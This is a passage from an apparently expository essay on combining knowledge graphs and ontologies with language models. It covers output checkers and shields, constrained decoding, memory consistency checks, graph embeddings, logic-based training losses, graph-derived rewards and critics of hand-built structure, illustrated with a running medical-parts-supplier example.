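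Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a design in which a language model suggests plans and outside programs, called critics, test them. If the critics are sound, every plan that passes is valid by their tests, however bad the model is. But the critics can't supply a good plan that the model never suggests. The title's claim that LLMs can't plan rests on out-of-date tests of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but the argument about critics doesn't depend on those tests.

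### Checking a query or an action

Suppose that somebody asks which parts Clinic A has bought, and the model writes the relation backwards:

```
?part  bought  Clinic A
?part  type    Part
```

The checker treats these lines as facts about some unnamed thing. The domain axiom for "bought" makes it a clinic and the second line makes it a part, but under the disjointness axiom nothing can be both, so the checker can reject the query without running it. If the query ran, it would probably return nothing, and the user might conclude that Clinic A had never bought a part.

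The checker can also send the model an error message identifying the axiom the query broke. In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024), the Ontology-based Query Check writes this message as an English sentence and prompts the model for a new query. If three repairs fail, it returns "unknown".

Actions are harder to check because an action that is harmless now can make a violation unavoidable later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial, error and reward. A "shield" either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the learner's chosen action if it is unsafe. The shield blocks only actions that risk breaking the rule.

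Suppose the supplier's rule is that no pump containing Valve V may leave the warehouse until somebody has replaced the valve, and that a courier takes everything on the loading bay at five o'clock. A shield has to stop the agent from moving such a pump to the bay, because it is too late to act once the courier arrives. Alshiekh and his co-authors give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

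Domain and range axioms can't express such a rule because they don't refer to what happens next. Shields use temporal logic, which has operators for "next", "always" and "eventually". The designer also has to supply a model of how the surroundings respond to each action, which can be rough as long as it errs on the side of caution. If the model leaves out the courier, the shield will let the pump onto the bay.

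### Why OWL axioms are not checks by default

According to Latent Space, another of Coyle's slides read "an OWL axiom is a rule a machine enforces". That is true only when an output contradicts the axioms. Under the open-world reading, an OWL reasoner fills a gap, such as Pump Y's missing parts list, instead of reporting it. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) credit this point to a 2009 paper by Boris Motik, Ian Horrocks and Ulrike Sattler, which showed that OWL axioms resembling database constraints do not work as checks under the language's standard semantics.

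The range axiom, "whatever something contains is a part", shows the difference. Suppose that a model proposes one of these facts:

| Proposed fact | What the graph records | OWL reasoner | Closed-world check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump Y contains Clinic B | Clinic B is a clinic | Contradiction | Flag |
| Pump Y contains Pump X | Pump X is a pump | Infers that Pump X is also a part | Flag |
| Pump Y contains Valve V | No type for Valve V | Infers that Valve V is a part | Flag |
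| Pump Y contains Valve V, though it really contains another valve | Valve V is a part | No objection | No objection |

Orzechowski and colleagues call the first kind of violation a contradiction because it is a violation under both readings. They call the next two kinds mismatches because they are violations only under the closed-world reading. An engineer who wants to catch mismatches can write the rule in SHACL, requiring everything a pump contains to have the recorded type Part. But if a reasoner runs first and adds the types it infers, the SHACL validator finds nothing missing.

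The closed-world reading catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. The third fact in the table might be true and fail only because nobody recorded a type for the valve. Allemang and Sequeda's checker goes further and treats two classes as incompatible unless the ontology lists one as a subclass of the other. If nobody has recorded that a hospital is a kind of clinic, it will reject a query about hospitals that bought pumps. Allemang and Sequeda acknowledge that OWL doesn't justify this assumption, but say that even well-kept ontologies usually leave out many disjointness axioms that the people who wrote them know to be true.

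Orzechowski and colleagues give another example, in which an agent correctly queries a graph for the population of Dublin. The data uses the relation "population", but the ontology never declares it, so the checker flags the query. In their tests on a public protein database, flags on real answers based on the published ontology were right barely more often than random flags.

### Deciding what an agent may remember

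An error in an agent's memory can affect every later task that draws on it, so some designers put the check there. Let O be the ontology, G the facts already in memory and Δ the proposed change. The agent accepts the change only if

O ∪ G ∪ Δ is consistent

*Automatic Ontology Construction Using LLMs as an External Layer of Memory* (Salovsky and Gorshkova, 2026) describes a system that works this way. Software extracts candidate facts from the conversation and from the model's own answers, matches the names to things already in the graph, and tests the result with SHACL and an OWL reasoner. Facts that pass go into the trusted graph, and the rest stay in the logs. The paper, by company employees, has no proper test of whether this improves the memory.

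The production move from Plant R to Plant S shows how a check can miss a conflict. Suppose an axiom states that each part is made at only one plant. The graph records Valve V as made at Plant R, and the agent reads that it is made at Plant S. Because OWL allows one thing to have two names, a reasoner concludes that Plant R and Plant S are the same plant, and therefore that Plant S is in Rotterdam. The check then passes, and the memory now contains these false conclusions.

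If somebody has stated that the two plants are different, the reasoner does find a contradiction. But the agent then rejects the new fact, which is true, and keeps the old one, which is out of date, because a consistency test keeps whichever fact arrived first. Cyc had a better procedure. Its software showed editors any existing entry that seemed to conflict with a new one. Lenat and Marcus thought such conflicts were usually helpful, because they led the editor to work out when or where each statement held. For the valve, the editor would give each plant its dates. An agent could do the same if its memory included dates and either the model or a person resolved the conflict.

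### Generating only paths that exist

The rules can also act before the model has finished writing. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, restrict a model so that the chain of facts it writes must exist in the graph. For a question about Pump X, software first collects every path of up to two links that starts there, including:

```
Pump X -> contains -> Valve V
Pump X -> contains -> Valve V -> made at -> Plant R
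```

It splits the paths into the word fragments that the model uses and stores them in a prefix tree, which merges paths with the same beginning. At each step it multiplies the model's probability for every possible next fragment w by

C(w) = 1 if w continues a stored path, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the model has written "Pump X → contains → Valve" and gives "W" a probability of 0.7 and "V" a probability of 0.2. No stored path continues with "W", so its probability becomes zero and the model writes "V".

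The constraint applies only to the path. After each path, the model writes a candidate answer freely. A second, larger model then reads ten paths with their candidates and writes the final answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the second model, the system gave at least one correct answer for 92.2% of the questions in one test set and 75.8% in a harder one. For the questions it answered correctly, all the paths existed in the graph, as the design guarantees.

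Luo and colleagues then removed the constraint. On the harder set, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but only 48.1% of those answers came with a path that existed in the graph. In one example, the unconstrained model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he was from Mobile, Alabama. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) concludes that following the graph and answering correctly are separate properties. The constraint improved accuracy on the easier set, but on the harder one it added few correct answers and mainly gave users a reason they could check.

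The model can also follow a path that exists in the graph but doesn't answer the question. Asked for the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, the constrained model went from Ferguson to his child and then to the child's other parent. The answer was correct, but the same path would lead equally well to a former partner. The two-link limit would also exclude the three-link chain from Plant R to Clinic A.

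Other systems restrict different kinds of output. *To Know is to Construct* (2026) uses a prefix tree so that an agent can recall only existing memory entries, while a separate process adds new concepts. The tree does not test whether the entries agree with each other. *ChopChop* (2025) applies richer rules to code. As the model writes a program, *ChopChop* checks whether any way of finishing it could still satisfy a given rule, such as that no operation receives the wrong type of data.

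### Consistent and still wrong

The last row of the table describes the most serious problem for this approach. In an example from Orzechowski and colleagues, an agent is asked who founded Dublin and looks up everybody who was born there. People have birthplaces and Dublin is a place, so the query satisfies every axiom, but the user gets a list of people who mostly had nothing to do with the city's founding. The checker can't detect the error because it is given the query but no formal statement of what the user wanted.

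A guarantee also covers only what the specification covers. The warehouse rule applies to pumps that contain Valve V, but the shield can apply it only to pumps that the graph lists as containing that valve. Nobody has recorded what is inside Pump Y, so the shield will let it through, and Clinic B may get the faulty valve even though the system followed its specification. The supplier could block every pump with an incomplete parts list, but that would also hold back many safe ones.

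The third difficulty, which Marra and colleagues emphasize most, is that a symbol must have the same meaning in the model's output as in the rules. Suppose a delivery note says that Pump Y's box contains a spare Valve V, and the model writes (Pump Y, contains, Valve V). In the ontology, "contains" refers only to installed parts. The triple still satisfies every axiom, so the supplier recalls a pump that may be safe. Networks that learn their own symbols can make similar mistakes, such as classing pedestrians as red lights because a car must stop for both.

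Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a sentence about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked almost right, but it had the date touching the object. An axiom that only physical things can touch would catch that error, but not a translation with the wrong person touching the object.

The rules may be wrong too. Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default, such as the rule that an animal with a head has just one. Cyc's arguments can run to a hundred steps. If each step used a rule that was right 99% of the time, and the exceptions were independent, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against an answer and weighs them. This is a sensible way to treat defaults, but it means that a conflict with the rules is a reason to suspect an output, not to reject it outright as the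 word "guardrail" suggests.

Lenat and Marcus thought simpler rules were not a solution. They called restricted languages such as knowledge graphs "baby-talk", because such languages cannot express what one person believes about another's plans. But expressive rules take a lot of computation to check. Cyc's general theorem prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and its developers switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem.

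### What a partial guarantee is good for

Defenders of enforcement accept most of these limits but argue that a rule can be worth enforcing even if it covers only part of what people want. A test before release shows how a model behaved on the test's questions, while an enforcement layer checks every output for as long as the system runs. If the shield's model of the warehouse is right, the supplier can be sure that no pump listed as containing Valve V will leave the warehouse, without having to understand the model's weights. The supplier can also replace the model with a newer one and keep the shield.

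Marra and colleagues suggest several weaker goals for cases where nobody can certify a whole system. Engineers can certify one component, prove a bound on the probability of a violation, or give a guarantee that holds only under stated operating conditions. Even these can require a lot of computation.

The approach works best where people can state the requirement exactly. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid, so it doesn't matter how a language model produced it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem. In protein design, a chemist may need a certain electric charge or a fixed number of some amino acid, and a solver can enforce that exactly while a neural network proposes the rest of the sequence. Researchers still have to test in the laboratory whether the protein does its job.

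## The case for training neural networks on symbolic knowledge

Checking a model's outputs after training can block bad ones, but it doesn't make the model better at producing good ones. Some researchers would therefore use symbolic knowledge during training. Marra and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind this work as the idea that if people write down the logical rules of a subject, a network has less to learn, so it could be smaller, need fewer examples and generalise better. A rule helps by excluding many of the functions that the network might otherwise fit to its data, but a wrong or overly strict rule can also exclude the correct function.

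Work on KBANN had already shown that approximate rules help most when examples are scarce. More recently, researchers have hoped that rules will also help networks handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. Marra and colleagues cite a hybrid system that did better than ordinary networks at adding longer numbers than it had trained on, and at solving Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks than it had seen in training. Both problems have exact rules, and the methods below vary in how exact they need the rules to be.

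### Triples as arithmetic

The loosest way to join the two is to use a graph's triples as training data. A knowledge graph embedding gives every entity and relation a list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists until simple arithmetic reproduces the triples. In TransE, the method that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, a relation is a movement from one point to another. For a triple with subject h, relation r and object t, training aims for

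h + r ≈ t

Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers for each entity, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that training has put Pump X at (1, 2) and Valve V at (3, 1), and has given "contains" the movement (2, −1). Then (1, 2) + (2, −1) = (3, 1), which is Valve V. Suppose also that Pump Y shares many other triples with Pump X, so training has put it nearby, at (1.2, 2.1). Nobody has recorded what Pump Y contains, but adding the same movement gives (3.2, 1.1), and a program can rank every entity by its distance from that point:

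| Candidate | Position | Distance from (3.2, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Valve V | (3, 1) | 0.22 |
| Valve W | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.67 |
| Rotterdam | (5, 4) | 3.41 |

This task is called link prediction. The result is only a guess, but it would tell the supplier which pump to open first.

To train the embeddings, software takes a recorded triple, replaces its subject or object at random, and adjusts the numbers until the recorded triple fits better than the altered one by a set margin. If Pump Y contains Valve V but the graph doesn't record it, the software may pick (Pump Y, contains, Valve V) as a false example and make that true triple fit worse. The method therefore leans towards a closed-world reading of the graph, which treats unrecorded triples as false.

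Bordes and colleagues trained TransE on a million entities and more than 17 million triples, and it beat earlier methods at link prediction on two knowledge bases. But its simple use of addition can erase differences between entities. If forty clinics bought Pump X, adding "bought" to each clinic's position should give the same point, which pulls all the clinics together. Later methods replace addition with other operations, partly for this reason.

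The computer scientist Claudia d'Amato objects that most embedding methods and their benchmarks ignore the schema. TransE has no way to include axioms, so nothing prevents it from predicting that Pump Y contains Rotterdam. *JediKG* (2026) reports that datasets with axioms keep only a few kinds, even when the original graph had a much richer ontology, and that a version of the Gene Ontology prepared for this research turns its axioms into plain facts. According to *Relational Message Passing for Fully Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2022), two common benchmarks, WN18RR and FB15k-237, have no ontology at all. Good results on such benchmarks therefore support learning from triples but provide very little evidence about ontologies.

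Some researchers have tried to bring the schema back into training and evaluation. *Schema First! Learn Versatile Knowledge Graph Embeddings by Capturing Semantics with MASCHInE* (2023) builds a small graph from the schema, trains embeddings on it, and uses them as the starting point for training on the facts. *Sem@K* (2023) instead measures the share of a model's top K predictions that respect the relation's domain and range. If the top three answers for Pump Y were the ones in the table, the score would be 2/3, because Rotterdam is not a part. The usual scores would not reflect this error, because they depend only on how high the correct answer ranks.

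### Passing messages along the links

A graph neural network makes more direct use of the graph, because the links determine which numbers the network combines. In one round of message passing, every node collects numbers from its neighbours, combines them with its own and stores the result. Suppose that each node in the supplier's graph holds one number for the risk of a fault, and that the new number is half the node's old one plus half the average of its neighbours'. Valve V is faulty, so it starts at 1:

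| | Rotterdam | Plant R | Valve V | Pump X | Clinic A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In round 1, Pump X's neighbours have values of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, and half of that is 0.25. Information about the fault reaches Clinic A only in round 2, through the pump.

This looks much like the PageRank calculation in HippoRAG 2, and it has the same flaw of treating Rotterdam like a customer. Unlike PageRank, a graph neural network learns how to combine the numbers. It can have separate weights for each relation, so if past recalls show that faults matter to the buyers of a pump but not to the city where a plant stands, training can shrink the weight on "located in".

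An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions before it is given any data. Graph neural networks have what Peter Battaglia and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, called a "relational inductive bias" in 2018. Their design assumes that things affect one another through their links, and that the same rule applies to every link of the same kind. The weights belong to the rule and not to particular nodes, so the network can run on a graph of pumps and clinics that was not in its training data. Basic TransE can't, because it has no position for a new pump. But the assumption also means that a missing link blocks the message, so Clinic B stays at zero however many rounds the network runs.

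*Relational Message Passing* goes further by handling relations that did not appear in training. It runs TransE on the ontology of NELL, a graph that a program at Carnegie Mellon University extracted from the web. This gives each relation, including the new ones, numbers that reflect its place in the ontology. For a new relation, the ontology supplies information that the training facts cannot, since none of them include that relation.

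### Penalising a broken rule

Neither of these methods asks the network to obey a rule. Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, does so by adding a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. The penalty is

−log P(the network's outputs satisfy the rule)

An ontology might include the axiom that no clinic is a part. Suppose a network reads a business record and assigns a probability of 0.6 that the item is a clinic and, separately, 0.5 that it is a part. If the two are independent, the probability that it is both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.7, and the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Lowering the probability of "part" to 0.1 would reduce the penalty to −ln 0.94, or about 0.06. Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing what the item is, so unlabelled records can contribute to training. But the network could also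 avoid the penalty by classifying everything as a part and nothing as a clinic, so training still needs some labelled examples.

The rule is not used after training. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the network therefore takes little compute to run, but it may break the rule on new inputs even if it never did so in training. In the terms of the previous section, semantic loss encourages compliance but does not enforce it.

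Logic Tensor Networks, which Kautz listed in his classification, build a similar penalty from fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. This avoids adding up probabilities over many cases. But two ways of writing the same rule can produce different penalties, so the outcome may depend on how the rule is phrased.

### Learning digits from their sums

DeepProbLog combines neural networks and symbolic knowledge most tightly, by putting a logic program between the network and the answer. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) trained the network on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The program contains one rule, that the sum of two images is the sum of the digits they show, and the network only has to recognise single digits.

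Suppose that the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2. It gives the second image 0.9 for a 2 and 0.1 for a 1. The sum can be 3 in two ways, as 1 + 2 or as 2 + 1, so the program computes

P(sum = 3) = 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74

If the label is 3, training should raise the probability that the program assigns to 3. The program calculates how much this probability changes with each of the network's outputs. It rises at a rate of 0.9 as the network's probability that the first image is a 1 increases, but at a rate of only 0.1 for a 2. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 1. Ordinary backpropagation uses these rates to adjust the network's weights. Over thousands of pairs, the network learns to read the digits without anyone having labelled them individually.

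*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares this with an ordinary network that takes both images and picks one of the 19 possible sums:

| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The advantage shrinks from 44 percentage points with 300 pairs to four with 30,000, the same pattern as in KBANN. The 67.2% is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The ordinary network in the table also processes each image separately before combining the results, so separate processing doesn't explain the advantage. In their 2018 tests, Manhaeve and colleagues used an ordinary network that took the two images as one joined picture. A second version, which applied the same weights to each image separately, did better but still learned more slowly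 than DeepProbLog and ended up less accurate.

With a few lines of the program changed and no further training, the recogniser also scored 93.4% on a new task, adding two-digit numbers. An ordinary network trained directly on 15,000 such sums scored 60.9%, and one trained on 1,500 got almost none right.

This is good evidence that the hypothesis holds under ideal conditions. Addition is a complete and exact rule, and handwritten digits are among the easiest images for a network to recognise. Hospitals and parts suppliers seldom have rules that determine the answer so fully.

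### Questions and rewards from a graph

Recent work on language models doesn't need knowledge to be as exact. A program follows links through a graph, and a language model turns each path into an exam question. This can produce thousands of questions whose answers follow from recorded facts. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, did this with a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. They created 24,660 multiple-choice training questions from paths of one to three links. The test had 3,675 questions from paths of two to five links, so some needed longer chains than any in training.

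They started with Qwen3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate worked answers to 19,660 of the questions. In the second, it answered the remaining 5,000 itself and received a reward for each attempt. A correct answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 1. A further reward depended on how many of the words naming things on the path appeared in the model's reasoning:

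path reward = min(1.2 × share of path words mentioned + 0.3 if at least two appear, 1.5)

After both stages of training, the model scored 83.6%, compared with 76.0% for a version trained only to imitate answers to all 24,660 questions. The gap grew to 11.1 points on chains of five links. The model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longer chains, but neither had trained on questions of this kind, and OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models.

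It is tempting to credit the path reward for this, but Kansal and Jha's own tests on a smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, suggest that it made a modest contribution:

| Reward in the second stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No second stage | 70.9% |
| Answer only | 79.5% |
| Path words only | 79.3% |
| Path words, with a heavy penalty for wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Path words, with an ordinary reward for right answers | 68.0% |

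About three-quarters of the improvement came from training with a reward for the answer alone. Adding path words to the reward gained another 2.7 points with one way of scoring answers, but with another, the model performed worse than it would have without this training stage.

The formula may explain some of this, because it counts words without checking whether the model has connected them correctly. If the path has four words and the reasoning mentions three, the path reward is 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.2. A wrong answer with that reasoning gets a total of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, more than the 0.1 for a correct answer whose reasoning mentions none of the words. In one response that Kansal and Jha present as an example of successful reasoning, the model picks the right option but says that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age".

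Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, removed the perverse incentive by giving the path reward only when the answer is right. They built their graph from a single neuroscience textbook. One language model extracted triples and two others voted on them, rejecting 1,843 of the first 8,000. A small specialised model then proposed more triples, which went through the same vote. The finished graph had 19,755 triples.

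Stephen and Jha trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on paths of one and two links and tested it on paths of three to five. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 87.3% after imitation and to 89.5% after the rewards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.8% without special training. They did not try a reward for answers alone, so nobody can tell how much of the last 2.2 points came from the paths.

Both studies show that a graph can produce useful practice material cheaply, but not that the material has to come from a graph. Neither compared its questions with ones that a language model wrote directly from a textbook or medical articles. Both also drew their test questions from the same graph as their training questions, so an answer that repeated an error in the graph would be marked correct. Stephen and Jha acknowledge that they have not tested open-ended questions or knowledge from outside their textbook.

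This approach also gives up the ability to look up and correct facts, which is what many supporters of graphs most want. If production of Valve V moves to another plant, the supplier can edit the triple in a moment, but a model trained on the old one needs more training.

### Right answers with the wrong meanings

A network that learns through a rule can satisfy it without learning what the rule's symbols mean, which Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut. Their main example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The training data pairs dashcam pictures with the correct action but doesn't label pedestrians or lights. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, and every red light for a pedestrian, still takes the correct action every time, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

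The fault appears when somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for people:

| On the road | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives on |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stops, correctly | Stops unnecessarily |

More pictures of the same kind would not help, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, because both have the same effect under the rule. The shortcut also makes the explanations that attract people to such systems unreliable, since the car reports a red light when it stops for a pedestrian.

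Sums can have the same problem. Suppose the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Here more examples do help. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, which in turn corrects 4. The example 5 + 3 = 8 then corrects 3, and therefore 2.

When DeepProbLog was trained on sets of three digit images with only the rule that the third digit is the sum of the first two, its network learned to read every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies that rule.

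One reply is that shortcuts often don't matter. Marconato and colleagues note that the car's decisions remain accurate and legal, so a company that needs only the decisions loses nothing. For anyone who wants to reuse or inspect the symbols, the most direct remedy is to label some of them. In another DeepProbLog experiment, networks had to tell whether two coins in a picture showed the same side. This task gives no clue about which side is heads, and the networks learned the intended meanings in only 11% of 100 runs. Adding ten fully labelled pictures raised that to 92%.

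Labels are less effective in realistic settings. In Marconato and colleagues' survey of results, labelling the concepts prevented every shortcut in tests with digits and simple shapes, but not in the driving task. Adding rules can help. For example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together distinguishes red lights from pedestrians. This works only where such a rule exists and somebody thinks of it. Engineers can at least check for shortcuts by training several networks and comparing the symbols they output. If the outputs match on when to stop but differ on where the pedestrians are, the rule does not determine what the symbols mean.

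### Adding up every possibility

The other difficulty is computation time. To find the probability of a sum, DeepProbLog must account for every combination of digits that could produce it. Two images have 100 possible readings, but two ten-digit numbers take twenty images, which have 10²⁰ possible readings. The general task, called weighted model counting, is to add up the probabilities of all the assignments of true and false that satisfy a formula. It is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

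Some problems avoid the worst case. DeepProbLog compiles each formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which it can reuse for questions of the same kind. Compiling took a hundredth of a second for single-digit sums and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game. A problem's structure can reduce the work even more. *DeepProofLog* (2025) adds long numbers column by column and passes only the carry to the next column. Each column then has at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, so adding two ten-digit numbers takes about 2,000 in total. But many formulas have no such structure, and their circuits can grow exponentially.

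Approximate methods are faster than exact ones but less certain. Some look at a sample of the combinations. Others keep a lower and an upper bound on the answer and narrow the gap until time runs out. If the bounds on P(sum = 3) are 0.71 and 0.78, they are close enough to determine which way to adjust the network during training, but not to certify that the probability exceeds 0.75. Marra and colleagues therefore expect fast approximations to be sufficient for training more often than for safety certification. They give protein design as an example of what is feasible. Researchers there used a shortcut like the one that made Markov logic practical, and trained on samples in which several thousand amino acids interact.

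In their paper, which came out of a CNRS workshop, Marra and colleagues also explain that only the neural network needs gradients. The symbolic part can be an ordinary solver or a program full of yes-or-no decisions. Many people think it must be differentiable too, because backpropagation depends on the effects of small changes, and this belief makes the methods seem less practical than they are. In the digit example, P(sum = 3) changes smoothly with the network's probabilities even if a non-differentiable program does the addition.

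Abductive learning reasons backwards from the label. Suppose the network reads two images as 1 and 1, but the label gives their sum as 3. A solver, which can be any existing program, looks for the smallest change that makes the sum correct, and the network then trains on the corrected digits as if a person had labelled them. But changing either digit to 2 would correct the sum, and if the solver changes the wrong one, the network learns from false labels.

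## The case that learning and search make built structure unnecessary

Somebody has to write symbolic knowledge down in a fixed form before it can be used to train a model, retrieved, or used to check outputs. Sceptics have argued for more than twenty years that this is often wasted work. In their best-known texts, which predate ChatGPT, they criticised web directories, the Semantic Web and chess programs, but people still use the same arguments against ontologies for language models.

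### Categories chosen before the question

The internet writer Clay Shirky (2005), in *Ontology is Overrated*, traced the habit of sorting things in advance to the library shelf. A book can be about several subjects but has to stand in one place, so a librarian must decide what it is mainly about. The Library of Congress put the Balkan Peninsula on the same level as Asia and Africa in its history section, which makes sense only as a way of dividing up shelves. Web pages don't need shelves, but Yahoo still hired an ontologist for its directory, which treated books as part of the humanities and gave them only a pointer under entertainment. Google instead looked for matching pages after the user entered a query, so it could find pages containing both "obstreperous" and "Minnesota", a category no cataloguer would have prepared.

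Shirky thought that fixing categories in advance forces people into "mind reading" and "fortune telling". A cataloguer who merges "movies", "film" and "cinema" is guessing that users mean the same thing by all three, and many don't. A librarian who filed a book about Dresden under East Germany was predicting that the country would last, but it ceased to exist in 1990.

The complaint about shelves doesn't apply to modern ontologies, because OWL lets a thing belong to any number of classes. But an ontology's author still has to guess which cases will come up. If the medical supplier sells a pump to a vet, the axiom that every buyer is a clinic implies that the vet's practice is a clinic, a case the axiom's author probably never considered.

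Shirky accepted that classification works for a small collection of stable things with clear boundaries, especially when the cataloguers and users are experts and some authority can settle disputes. He gave the periodic table as the best example and the web as nearly the worst. Biomedicine's success with ontologies fits this account. Companies fall in between, since a manager can impose a definition but the products keep changing.

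Shirky's alternative also keeps one part of a knowledge graph, its unique identifiers. Two libraries can merge their collections without agreeing on any categories, because every book has an ISBN, a number that identifies it worldwide. Shirky wanted the web to work the same way, using web addresses as identifiers and letting anyone label them. His argument is therefore much stronger against shared classes and axioms than against plain facts about identified things.

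### Agreement and abundance

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) thought that engineers already understood Semantic Web technology and that the remaining hurdles were mostly practical and social. They quoted Gruber's remark that "every ontology is a treaty" among people with some common motive for sharing. Software cannot supply that motive, and a market leader may lack it because common definitions would help its competitors.

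Cost was another obstacle. Project Halo spent $10,000 per page to encode knowledge from a chemistry textbook. At that rate, encoding a trillion web pages would cost $10 quadrillion. Language models can now draft axioms for far less, but rivals would still have to agree on a shared ontology.

They also argued that formal labels leave most of the interpretation undone. Even if every website labels the same field "Company Name", the entry "HP" could mean Hewlett-Packard or Helmerich & Payne, and "Joe's Pizza" could mean any of hundreds of restaurants. A knowledge graph can give each company its own identifier, but when a new record arrives, a person or program still has to choose the right identifier from the context.

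Halevy and his co-authors preferred to learn meanings from the way people use words, which doesn't require anyone to define them. Researchers had extracted 2.5 million distinct sets of column headings from 150 million tables on the web. If "Company" and "Company Name" rarely appear in the same table, but both regularly appear beside the same other headings, they are probably synonyms, because a table needs only one of them.

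Learning in this way takes a great deal of data. In one experiment, a program removed unwanted objects from photographs and filled the holes with pieces of other pictures. It did badly with thousands of pictures and quite well with millions. A medical supplier has perhaps a few hundred tables, which is too few. A language model helps because it has already learned from other people's text how people use the words in those tables.

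Halevy and colleagues still saw a use for logic. They called the choice between hand-built ontologies and statistics a false dichotomy, and praised a system that used relational logic on text from 100 million web pages. To answer a multi-hop question such as which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis, the system could combine two facts found in ordinary sentences, that kale is high in calcium and that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis.

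### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the broadest argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He described a pattern he saw throughout seventy years of AI research, in which researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program and it helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes the program.

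The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make the extra computation harder to use. He wanted agents that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered".

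Cyc fits the pattern well, and KBANN fits it on a small scale, since its lead shrank as examples accumulated. But Sutton's own account of computer vision allows for some built-in structure. He notes that modern networks still use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in a picture. The designer assumes that an edge looks the same wherever it appears, but doesn't tell the network what a chair looks like. A graph neural network has similarly general built-in structure. An axiom that every pump is a device is much more specific, so learning and search are more likely to make it unnecessary.

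Sutton has doubts about language models too, although people often cite his essay in support of them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that search and learning had "totally won" against symbolic methods. But he also called language models "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and expected systems that learn from experience to supersede them. Rogers (2026) quotes this remark in a talk on what she calls the "human knowledge loophole" in the bitter lesson. A language model and a knowledge graph both depend on what people have written down, but the model has the advantage that people didn't have to write it in triples.

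### Reading and searching instead of modelling

The current argument, which draws on all of these texts, is that language models already handle the meanings of words, organisations keep most of what they know in documents, and an agent that can search repeatedly can find the connections when somebody needs them.

*Why LLMs Don't Need Ontologies (But Knowledge Graphs Do)*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer VP(WP) (2026), makes the first claim. ChatGPT can produce a good pasta recipe without consulting an ontology because the people who wrote its training text shared an understanding of what things are and how they relate, and the model learned this from their sentences. But VP(WP) admits that models sometimes break basic rules that an ontology would enforce. A pasta recipe is also an easy test, because the training text contains thousands of them and a slightly wrong one does no harm.

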